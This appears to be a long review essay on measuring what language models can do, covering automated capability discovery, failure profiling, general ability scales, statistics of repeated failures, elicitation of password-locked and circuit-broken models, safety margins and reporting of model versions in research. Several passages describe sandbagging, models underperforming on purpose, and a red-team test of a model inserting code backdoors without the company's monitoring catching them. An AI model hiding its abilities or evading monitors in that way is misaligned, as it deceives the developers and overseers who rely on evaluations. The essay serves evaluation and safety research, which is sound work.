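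The table is more informative than the F1 score. The automated scoring caught only about a fifth of the answers that people considered wrong. When it did mark an answer wrong, people agreed in only 41% of cases. In one such case, GPT-4o correctly gave 1 and −2.5 as the solutions to $2x^2 + 3x - 5 = 0$, but the automated scoring marked the answer wrong. A developer who used the archive as a list of weaknesses would have to check every entry.

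Agreement was worst on the tasks that people rated very difficult. As tasks got harder, the automated success rate stayed about the same, while the success rate according to people fell steeply. Many of these disagreements may be due to human mistakes, since people had at most two minutes per task and weren't chosen for their knowledge of law or mathematics. For the hard tasks, neither set of verdicts is reliable enough to show what GPT-4o could do.

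The method also has a model write a report on the model being tested. GPT-4o's report on itself describes "a surprising depth of understanding in legal principles", based on its perfect score in the legal cluster. Because the judge is so lenient, a lawyer would need to confirm that conclusion.

Lu and colleagues also had to choose the surprising results by hand. They first asked the survey participants which results surprised them, but the participants picked about 37%, far too many to be useful. The researchers then asked the model to predict what people would find surprising, but it flagged trivial successes and missed odd failures.

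### The limits of the scientist's imagination

When a scientist model generates the tasks, the search depends on which tasks that model produces rather than on which ones a benchmark's designers think of. To see how much this matters, Lu and colleagues changed one of the two models at a time.

| Scientist | Subject | New task families from 5,000 proposals | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
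| GPT-4o | Llama3-8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

With GPT-4o as scientist, the two subjects got tasks from largely the same fields, although Llama3-8B failed far more of the puzzles. When Claude replaced GPT-4o as scientist and the subject stayed the same, the tasks changed a great deal. Claude proposed languages for alien species, music based on quantum physics and 172 families about "quantum-inspired" linguistics.

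Lu and colleagues also ran the search three times with GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, for 500 proposals each, and got similar collections of tasks. They call such a collection a stable "capability signature" of the subject. But if the collection changes more with the scientist than with the subject, it reflects the scientist at least as much as the subject.

About 20% of proposals were still passing the novelty filter at the end of the main run. Lu and colleagues reasonably infer that the search hadn't uncovered everything GPT-4o could do. A longer run might not uncover the rest, because a model can keep producing variations on familiar themes. They recommend using several scientist models together, which should help with blind spots that the models don't share.

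The problem may be worse for a new model that is much stronger than its predecessors. An older model acting as the scientist may not think of tasks that need the new abilities, or may be unable to score them. A new model can test its own abilities, but then an error in its knowledge can affect its questions, answers and scoring in the same way.

However, the scientist can find weaknesses it has never read about. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and the Llama3-8B model in the experiment came out in July 2024. GPT-4o still found that Llama3-8B couldn't rotate a three-by-three grid of numbers and that some logic puzzles made it repeat itself endlessly.

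The subject also had no tools and could write at most 1,000 tokens per reply, so a failure may reflect these limits more than the model's abilities. Brief fine-tuning, as Harding and Sharadin suggest, might have brought out more of those abilities. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting as few as 10 to 100 of a model's parameters can close a performance gap by up to half.

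Lu and colleagues recommend using their method alongside existing tests, and suggest using better judges, and stronger reasoning models as the scientists. Another project, *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, makes the search more systematic. A language model divides a field into separate abilities and writes tasks for each. A statistical procedure then estimates how well the subject does across the whole field and picks the most informative tests to run next. This should leave fewer gaps within a field, but somebody still has to choose the field.

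### Searching for systematic failures

In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) narrowed the search to failures. They cite an AI company's release of a model that agreed too readily with its users, a fault that extensive testing had missed.

The method starts with an existing benchmark. A profiler model receives some of the questions, the tested model's answers and written reasoning, and a record of which answers were wrong. It proposes a possible weakness and writes new questions to test for it. Software keeps the questions that the tested model gets wrong and checks them for variety. Another procedure then groups the proposed weaknesses and questions under short descriptions, such as one about false claims repeated in the input.

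The search found hundreds of these descriptions, while an earlier method produced eight. OpenAI's o3-mini was more likely to accept a made-up claim if the input repeated it. GPT-4o mixed up current and historical law. Claude 3.5 Sonnet linked progress in quantum computing too closely with progress towards artificial general intelligence.

Brown and colleagues discovered the quantum computing error by testing whether the model's forecasts were consistent with each other. The probability that two events both happen must satisfy

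$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ if $A$ happens. If a model gives $A$ a 40% chance and gives $B$ a 50% chance if $A$ happens, it should give both together a 20% chance. An answer of 35% is a mistake whatever happens later. This kind of test needs neither a judge's opinion nor a known answer, so it avoids the main weakness of Lu's method.

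The choice of profiler also mattered when Brown and colleagues tested GPT-4o's forecasts. DeepSeek-R1 found questions with an average inconsistency score of 0.62, compared with 0.33 for the weaker Llama-3.1-70B. Access to the tested model's reasoning helped the profiler write harder legal questions but generally made no difference on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions.

Many of the failures are shared across models, and weaker models usually failed the questions written to make a strong model fail. To find weaknesses that set a model apart, Brown and colleagues ranked the descriptions by how poorly the benchmark scores predicted which models would fail.

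Because the method keeps only questions that the model got wrong, the results can't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. This selection can also create false patterns. If a model answers 50 of 1,000 questions wrong at random, a language model asked to find themes in those mistakes will probably find some. Testing each guess on new questions reduces this risk, but Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets are small and noisy. A run needs about a million input tokens to produce around 50 useful questions.

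Lu's search can find both abilities and failures in fields that nobody chose beforehand. Brown and colleagues' method searches more deeply within a field that a benchmark already covers, so it's better suited to finding undiscovered faults in a known use, such as reading contracts.

### Predicting success from general scales

No search can try every task. But if most tasks combine the same few demands in different ways, a tester could use a model's performance on some tasks to predict its performance on others. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) introduces ADeLe, a system based on this idea.

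ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover knowledge of different fields. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone has moved without her knowing may be at level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for working with numbers.

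Written rules with examples define each level. GPT-4o applied them to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and on a sample of these, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people. Each question also has a separate score for how hard it is to guess, since a multiple-choice question can be easy to get right by luck.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only the questions for which that demand is the highest. They plot the success rate at each level and fit a curve of the form

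$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - d)}}$$

where $d$ is the level of demand, $\theta$ is the model's ability and $k$ determines how steep the curve is. When the demand equals the ability, the chance of success is 50%. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, so it should usually succeed on questions at level 3 and usually fail at level 5. At level 5, its success rate was in fact below 40%.

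An average score changes with the mix of questions. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of these science questions right, but adding many level 5 questions would lower that average. Its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would stay the same. The ability figure also doesn't depend on which other models were tested, unlike estimates from ordinary item response theory.

A model's 18 abilities make up its profile. Zhou and colleagues illustrate a prediction with four scales:

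| Scale | Model's ability | Task's demand |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0 |

The model has more than enough ability on three scales but falls two levels short on B, so it will probably fail. With an illustrative $k$ of 1.5, its chance of success on scale B alone is $1/(1+e^{3}) \approx 5\%$. Rewriting the task to lower the demand on B from 4 to 1 would raise that chance to $1/(1+e^{-1.5}) \approx 82\%$. So the profile also suggests why the model would fail and what might help.

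For their actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical model for each of 15 language models. It takes a question's 18 demands and its guessing score, and estimates the chance of a right answer. They measured the quality of the predictions with a figure called AUROC. Take one question that the language model got right and one that it got wrong, both at random. AUROC is the probability that the prediction was higher for the one it got right. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are some of the results published by the ADeLe Team, as the developers call themselves:

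| Language model | New questions from familiar tasks | Questions from unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.882 | 0.851 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.870 | 0.843 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.853 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.781 | 0.732 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The small drop on unfamiliar tasks is the most impressive result. Rival methods that worked directly from the text of the questions did about as well on familiar tasks but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

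*ADeLe*, an article by Microsoft, one of the project's partners, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure appears to be the AUROC for new questions from familiar tasks, and the AUROC for unfamiliar tasks was about 0.85 for these two models. AUROC also differs from accuracy, which is the share of predictions that are correct. If a model gets 90% of questions right, a forecaster who always predicts success is right 90% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.5.

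The scales can also explain conflicting claims about a model. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one test of reasoning and below 15% on another because the second demands much more. The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks are meant to measure with what their questions require. By its strict measure of agreement, nine scored zero and the best scored 40%. For example, many questions meant to test reasoning also require specialised knowledge.

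But the scales don't fully solve the problem of abilities that nobody thought to test. The ADeLe Team chose the 18 demands in advance, so a model could have an important ability that none of them captures. The predictions also cover only text questions like those in existing benchmarks. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and the team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. The scales have no upper limit, but testers would need harder questions to find the point at which a much stronger model fails half the time.

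The ADeLe Team argues that a full profile predicts more than a single number can. It compares its scale for how long a task takes with time horizons from the evaluation group METR, which describe a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. A single number is easier to understand and track over time, but it can't show that a model is strong in logic and weak in spatial reasoning.

### Agents with tools

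*Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, by Zhou, Yang and colleagues, uses a loop much like Lu's to train agents that browse the web. One model proposes tasks based on information about a website, the agent attempts them, and another model judges the results. These verdicts serve as rewards for training the agent. The agents' success on websites and tasks kept out of training improved by about half. However, testers can no longer use the tasks a model has practised on to measure how it handles unfamiliar ones.

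*SecProbe* (2026), a newer example of testing, generates cybersecurity tasks for coding agents and uses item response theory to decide which tasks to create next. It covers nine models, each in two harnesses. Starting from the same 150 tasks, it took 94 more to reach a set level of information about the agents' ability, compared with 178 when tasks were created at random and 196 when they were created all at once. Like the method of Brown and colleagues, it searches efficiently within a chosen field but wouldn't discover an ability outside it.

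Nobody seems to have published a run of Lu's method on the frontier models of late 2026, or on agents with unfamiliar tools. A test with unfamiliar tools should be possible, because the scientist already writes its tasks in Python. It could write a new tool along with each task, such as a version of `morv` with different units and a different rule for heavy parcels. Code could then compare the agent's price with the right one, so a lenient judge wouldn't affect the score.

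General scales would be harder to adapt. The demands of a job with `morv` depend on whether the agent has documentation, so raters would have to score each combination of job and interface separately. A model's profile would also need to specify the harness, since Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on it.

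## Whether failures can show that a model cannot do something

In their search, Lu and colleagues counted GPT-4o as lacking an ability if it succeeded in fewer than three of five attempts. But failure is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than success is that it has one. If a model writes a long program that works, it must have the skill, because luck doesn't produce such programs. When the program doesn't work, the model may lack the skill, but the cause may also be a confusing prompt, too little room to reason or a harness that deleted the model's notes.

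### An early warning about GPT-3

Soon after OpenAI gave outside testers access to GPT-3 in 2020, people noticed that a model's failure at a task doesn't prove it can't do the task. A heading in Gwern Branwen's *GPT 3* (2020), a long record of experiments with the model, reads "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence", where sampling means having the model write text. By July people were quoting the line elsewhere, for example in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a MetaFilter discussion. Another early user, Arram Sabeti, warned in *GPT-3* that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work.

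Branwen had good examples. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis looked for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong, but they asked them through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on an altered version of the model. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them. In OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 scored below chance on a test of word meanings, but better prompts raised its score above 70%. It also translated French better with no examples than with the ten in OpenAI's prompt, apparently because it treated the examples as a story to continue.

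Branwen's standard is whether any prompt works. Testers who took that literally could never show that a model can't do something, because there would always be another prompt to try. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has an ability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out. For a translation task, a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary wouldn't be reasonable. They point out that even under this narrower definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because the right prompt may be hard to find.

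In practice, Branwen did treat failures as evidence of inability, after ruling out four other common causes: too little space in the input, a bad prompt, the cutting of text into tokens (which hides individual letters and digits from the model) and random choices of the next token. Branwen also checked the probabilities behind the answers, for example when GPT-3 had to tell whether a row of digits contained an even or an odd number of ones. GPT-3 gave the two possible answers almost exactly equal probability, however many examples it had. This is better evidence of inability than a wrong answer, because a model that had learned even part of the rule would have given the right answer a higher probability.

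### What twenty failures show

Repeated trials turn "it failed" into a number. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest success rate that still gives this result a 5% chance is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model fails all 20 trials, $p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$, so a tester can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 14%. If the rate were higher, 20 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. If the model instead succeeds in all 20 trials, the tester can say with the same confidence that the rate is above about 86%.

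| Trials | If all fail, the success rate is below | If all succeed, it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 54.9% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 74.1% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 86.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 99.0% |

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem when a new treatment has caused no complications so far. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 warning by Hanley and Lippman-Hand that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero. The same caution appears in other fields. In the quantum computing paper *Exact Mixed-Locality Encodings for Resource-Constrained QAOA* (2026), one method had no successes in 30 runs, and the researchers reported an upper limit of 9.5% on its success rate rather than calling success impossible.

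It takes many failures to rule out a rare success. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the number needed to put the success rate below a chosen level $\varepsilon$ as $\log(0.05)/\log(1-\varepsilon)$, rounded up. This is 299 failures for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Even a 0.1% success rate can matter, because a person who can recognise a success can keep trying. In 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$.

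These limits apply only to the setup and the kind of task in the test. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 failed all 20 episodes in the hardest version of ScrambleToolBench, so its completion rate there is probably below 14%, but a stored memory like the one that helped Gemini 3.1 Pro might raise it. A model that fails 20 times to get a price from `morv` without documentation might succeed every time with a page of it. Testers can draw tasks at random from a long list, but nobody has a list of every possible prompt and harness, so no number of failures in one setup gives a limit for the others.

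The attempts also have to be independent. If a model makes the same mistake every time it sees a task, five attempts at each of four tasks may reveal little more than one attempt at each, and four failures only put an upper limit of 53% on the success rate. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) accounts for this by keeping the three attempts at each question together when calculating the uncertainty of a score.

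### Models that need a password

Statistics can't show whether a better prompt or more training would have turned the failures into successes. To find out how well elicitation methods work, researchers need a model that fails a test although they know it has the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by fine-tuning them to answer as well as they could when the input contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the results with the models' scores with the password.

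Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Demonstrations from one subject usually recovered performance in others too, sometimes even when each subject had its own password.

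The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to tell good answers from bad but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the programming ability but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it hardly ever produced a correct solution. The training therefore had almost nothing to reward.

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made password-locked models harder to unlock by adding circuit-breaking, a kind of training that changes the model's internal representations as well as its output when the password is missing. They tested password-locked models with and without circuit-breaking on multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction and on programming problems.

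They tried two ways of recovering the ability besides fine-tuning and putting a few demonstrations in the input (few-shot prompting). In prefilling, the tester writes the first words of the model's reply, for example a phrase that commits it to giving the correct answer, and the model continues from there. In steering, the tester adjusts the model's internal numbers while it runs, without changing the input, to push it towards a certain behaviour.

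Prompting recovered the ability of both kinds of model on the multiple-choice questions, but steering did not. On programming, only further training recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. This worked with either good solutions or examples that taught the model not to refuse. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible, and a combination of prompting methods where it isn't.

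A newer test complicates this advice. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tried the standard methods on locked versions of two Mistral models. The base model had learned only to predict text, and the instruct model had also learned to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%.

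| Method | Base, password-locked | Instruct, password-locked | Base, circuit-broken | Instruct, circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five demonstrations in the input | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

Fine-tuning did worse than simple prompting on both password-locked models. The lock had taught the model to give wrong answers, and the 17.8% score, which is below chance, suggests that the lock was still partly working. A likely reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues apparently fine-tuned on only four demonstrations, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for questions of this type. The results also varied widely between runs.

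No method worked on all four models. With five demonstrations, the password-locked base model scored far above guessing but the circuit-broken one barely improved, while prefilling worked well on both. The circuit-broken instruct model reached only 34% with the best of these methods. A tester who didn't know about the lock might well have concluded that the model didn't know the subject, although its password-locked version scored 51%. Trying several methods and keeping the best result is much safer than relying on one, but it can still miss an ability.

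### Abilities hidden on purpose and abilities nobody has found

The abilities that testers miss in a new model are mostly ones that nobody has tried to hide. These may be harder or easier to bring out than an ability deliberately locked behind a password.

Some natural cases do resemble a password lock. GPT-3's score on the word-meaning test rose when the wording changed, so the right wording worked much like a password. GPT-6 Astra's results on the Standard harness are different, because the software kept deleting reasoning the model needed and nothing was suppressing its ability to play the games. Greenblatt and colleagues limit their claims accordingly. Their models show whether a method can recover what some prompt would have revealed, but not what tools, a better harness or much longer training could add.

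Greenblatt and colleagues also give reasons why a lock may be unusually easy to undo. It depends on one simple condition, whereas a natural failure may depend on the context in complicated ways. Before locking a model, they usually trained it to do the task especially well, which may have made the ability easier to bring out than an undiscovered one would be. And the locked model's weak answers were attempts to imitate good ones, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point.

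They tested part of this worry with small models that learned to apply simple functions to rows of digits. Some had the lock from the start of their training and others got it afterwards. The first group needed two to four times as many demonstrations, but they were eventually unlocked. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) raises a similar concern about models that researchers had trained to keep a secret. Those models learned their secrets in a single round of fine-tuning. A secret learned over long and varied training might be spread more widely through the model and be harder to extract.

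Even with perfect locks, researchers can lock only an ability that they have already seen, because they need the unlocked score for comparison. They therefore can't use locks to check whether elicitation would find an ability that no prompt has ever revealed. They can still use them to reject bad elicitation methods. If steering can't recover an ability that researchers know is present, its failure to find an ability in a new model is poor evidence that the ability is absent.

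### When elicitation gives an upper limit

A test score normally sets only a minimum, but a safety assessor needs a maximum. Clymer, in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, sets out what a developer would have to show to get one. (Redwood Research is an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI.) The evaluation has four steps, and one of Clymer's examples concerns a model that writes code for a company:

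1. **Choose a measure of harm.** Here it is the number of backdoors, hidden flaws that an attacker could use later, that the model puts into the code.
2. **Build a test task that resembles the real one.** The model gets programming problems and tries to insert backdoors without the company's monitoring catching them.
3. **Elicit the model's best performance.** A red team, a group of people playing the attacker, prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks.
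4. **Extrapolate.** The researchers make a cautious estimate of how many backdoors would get through in real use.

Good elicitation can't make up for a bad test task. If the backdoors in the test are easier to spot than those in the company's real code, the estimate will be too low however skilled the red team is.

Clymer separates two things that elicitation may have to put an upper bound on. One is what people can do with the model by prompting it, building a harness for it or training it further. The developer can estimate this by comparing the red team with the people it stands in for. A hundred full-time contractors probably have more time and skill than all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model, so the terrorists probably won't achieve anything the contractors couldn't.

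When the model meets new situations in real use, it might also show dangerous behaviour that never appeared in the tests, as if a user had typed a password that nobody knew about. Comparing the skills of two groups of people doesn't help here. The developer has to argue that the tests brought out the model's full ability, and that argument depends on the method.

With prompting, the developer usually starts from a version of the model trained to help with any request, including harmful ones. The developer lists the reasons why this model might still underperform, such as reluctance to cause harm or a habit of answering as an ordinary person would. The developer must then argue that the training removed most of these causes and that any others are unlikely. Training can remove a cause only if the cause shows up during training. Reluctance to cause harm probably will, as long as some of the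 training tasks are harmful. The weak point in the argument is that the developer's list may be incomplete.

With **fine-tuning** on the dangerous task, the developer doesn't need to know why the model underperforms, but three other things have to be true:

- Whatever holds the model back in the final test also holds it back on the training tasks. With ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for the test, one of the test tasks may be unlike anything in training.
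- The training rewards better performance. This fails if people can neither demonstrate the best strategy nor recognise it. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to copy the experts might make them worse.
- The training corrects the underperformance that it penalises. It may need more demonstrations than the developer can afford, and a rare failure may affect the training too little to be corrected. Some skills may be out of reach altogether, such as learning on the job over a month, if the model was never trained over such long periods.

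Experiments with locked models give some support to the claim that training corrects what it penalises. But when Greenblatt and colleagues used poor demonstrations, taken from a weaker Llama model, the locked models did better than Llama but often stayed far below their performance with the password, no matter how many demonstrations were used. The researchers point out that this weakens an evaluation in which Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

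A model might also underperform on purpose, and its failures would then be no evidence that it lacked the ability.

Clymer doesn't claim to have a proof, and treats the effectiveness of elicitation as an empirical question. Still, on this argument, a red team's failure to make a model do something can be evidence that certain people, with certain resources, are unlikely to succeed in a particular deployment. The red team must have been at least as capable as those people, and the test must have resembled the real task. Even then, the failure doesn't establish that no effort would ever succeed.

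### How much more effort adds to a score

The size of the gap between an ordinary test and a thorough one varies enormously. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much more room to work than usual. The models could use millions of tokens, had their older input summarised when it grew too long, and could submit an answer up to 999 times. These are the average gains from raising the token budget beyond the largest one in common use:

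| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

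The two small gains at the bottom have different explanations. On SWE-Bench Pro, the token budget started large and less than doubled. On HealthBench, it grew more than 600-fold, so a lack of tokens clearly wasn't limiting the models. Yet the share of good answers on HealthBench rose by 14 points when the models could submit more than once and the best submission counted. So a score that has stopped rising with one kind of help may still rise with another.

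Some of the gains depend on generous rules. An attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, but a real user may not know which one to pick. In half the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. FrontierMath's average comes from only 12 problems, and the gain differed widely between models.

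The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body where McFadyen and several colleagues work, reports related results in *More compute, more capability*. Models solved about 8% of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks only when they had a budget of at least 10 million tokens. No model with a budget under 30 million finished a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In a separate comparison of seven models on simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million.

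AISI therefore recommends plotting a score against the budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a minimum estimate of the model's ability. A curve that levels off at a low score is much better evidence of inability. On the simulated company network, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score levelled off early, and McFadyen and colleagues think the model had probably reached the limit of its ability. They add that a different harness might still have helped.

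Starace measured the effect of the harness on GAIA, a set of everyday research tasks that require browsing, reading files and reasoning. Across three harnesses and five models, the largest difference between harnesses for a single model was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks. That figure excludes runs that a software fault spoiled, and counting them as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. One of the harnesses also had different tools from the other two. For GPT-5.5, the difference on the same tasks was 6 points. Starace also cites an older result from Pimpale and colleagues in 2025, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot, a difference similar to the largest one on GAIA.

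### Safety margins

If a test shows only the minimum a model can do, a cautious developer can add a margin to the result. Suppose a company has promised extra security for any model that can complete half of a set of dangerous tasks, and the best result in its tests is 30%. The model stays below the threshold if further elicitation might add 10 points. But if it might add 28, as the choice of harness did for Opus 4.7, the total is 58% and the company should already be providing the extra security. Clymer likewise accepts imperfect elicitation if the margin is large enough to cover what it missed.

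Choosing the size of the margin is the hard part. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that protections have to go beyond the abilities a test has demonstrated, but that nobody can be certain how far. A participant in the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* suggests giving up on strict guarantees and forecasting a 95% range for the model's abilities. If the top of that range crosses an agreed threshold, the developer treats the model as dangerous. The rule is workable, but the range has to come from experience with earlier models, and the gains in McFadyen and colleagues' tests varied from 0.3 to 12 points depending on the benchmark.

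Newer models may also need a larger margin than older ones. On GAIA's harder tasks, the strongest Claude model gained the most from a better harness, although Starace had predicted that the choice of harness would matter less for stronger models. AISI also found that newer models benefit more from extra tokens. For the best models on its cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task they could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14.

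A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the tests as elicitation methods improve and restrict the model if the results get worse. For this reason, Clymer's argument covers only a fixed deployment and has to be redone whenever conditions change. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't take them back, so the margin has to cover every method anyone invents later.

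## How claims about what models can do are reported

The size of a safety margin depends on how thorough the test was, and readers can judge that only if the tester describes the test. If a paper reports that "AI" failed at a task, readers also need to know which model failed, when, and with what settings. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) checked how often published research gives these details. They searched an index of academic papers for tests of language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law, programming, education and science, and found 18,574 papers, nearly all from January 2022 to April 2026. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to extract the details from every title and abstract, and from the full text of the 4,766 papers available in a usable form.

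### Measuring the distance from the best model

Gringras and Salahshoor compared old and new models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. The index combines results from benchmarks in coding, mathematics, agent tasks, general knowledge and writing. Epoch uses item response theory to jointly estimate how difficult the benchmarks are and how able the models are, so a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more than the same result on an easy one. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. A single ECI score means little except in comparison with another model's score.

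For each paper, the researchers calculated

$$\text{gap} = \mathrm{ECI}_{\text{best available}} - \mathrm{ECI}_{\text{best tested}}$$

A paper's gap is the score of the best public model at the time of the test minus the score of the best model in the paper. For example, if the best model in a paper was Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and the best public model at the time was Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9), the gap is 7.9 points.

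The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which the researchers could calculate one. That is a little less than a typical step between model generations, which they put at about 12 points. About 17% of the papers had no gap because they tested the best model available.

The gap between the best available model and the models in the papers grew by 4.07 points a year. Over roughly the same period, the best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year, so the models in the papers must have improved by around 8. Researchers move to newer models, but more slowly than companies release them.

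The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, and only 18.4% of the full-text papers give a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test happened 180 days before publication. They also tried other assumptions:

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap in ECI points |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 |
| 180 days | 10.45 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |
| No assumption (746 papers with stated dates) | 3.52 |

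The papers with stated dates may be unusually careful, and they aren't a balanced sample, since 28% of medical papers gave a date but only 5% of programming papers did. Still, their gap is close to the result for a one-year delay, so 180 days may be too short. In that case, researchers choose fairly good models, which age before the paper appears. The researchers would then be less at fault, but their readers would still get results for models well behind the best available. The gap in the first row, which mostly compares the tested model with the best one on the day of publication, is nearly 15 points.

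The median gap was also positive and growing on two other scales, one based on people's votes between pairs of answers and the other on a different collection of benchmarks. However, Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has equal steps like a thermometer, on which each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. A 10-point gap in 2023 may therefore represent a different loss of ability from a 10-point gap in 2026, so the direction of the trend is more certain than its rate.

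### Older models, weaker versions and unstated settings

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into three parts, the first of which is the age of the models tested. They counted 810 papers, out of the 8,775 from 2025, that tested nothing better than GPT-3.5. Most of these named only "ChatGPT", without a version, which the researchers assumed meant GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they used dates to make a better guess at the version, the median gap fell only to 9.01 points.

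The second part is the use of weaker versions. Companies often sell a cheap model alongside a stronger one, such as GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. In 4,014 papers, a stronger model from the same family, released within 90 days of the tested one, was already available. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points.

This is the audit's least reliable number. The difference could only be positive, because the researchers selected papers for which a stronger relative existed. In 2,588 of the 4,014 papers, the two models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the researchers' data lists as exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier, and using that date puts the pair just outside the limit and lowers the median to 8.54. GPT-4 was also a new generation rather than a stronger version of the same product, so many of these cases would fit better under age.

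The third part is unstated settings. These are the shares of full-text papers that reported each detail, where it applied to the model:

| Detail | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

Only 2.2% of abstracts on reasoning models said whether reasoning was turned on. Leading journals may do better on some points. The audit cites a study by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in highly ranked journals. Of those papers, 96.9% gave the model's version, 50.9% gave the date of the test, and only 6.3% said whether the model had access to the web.

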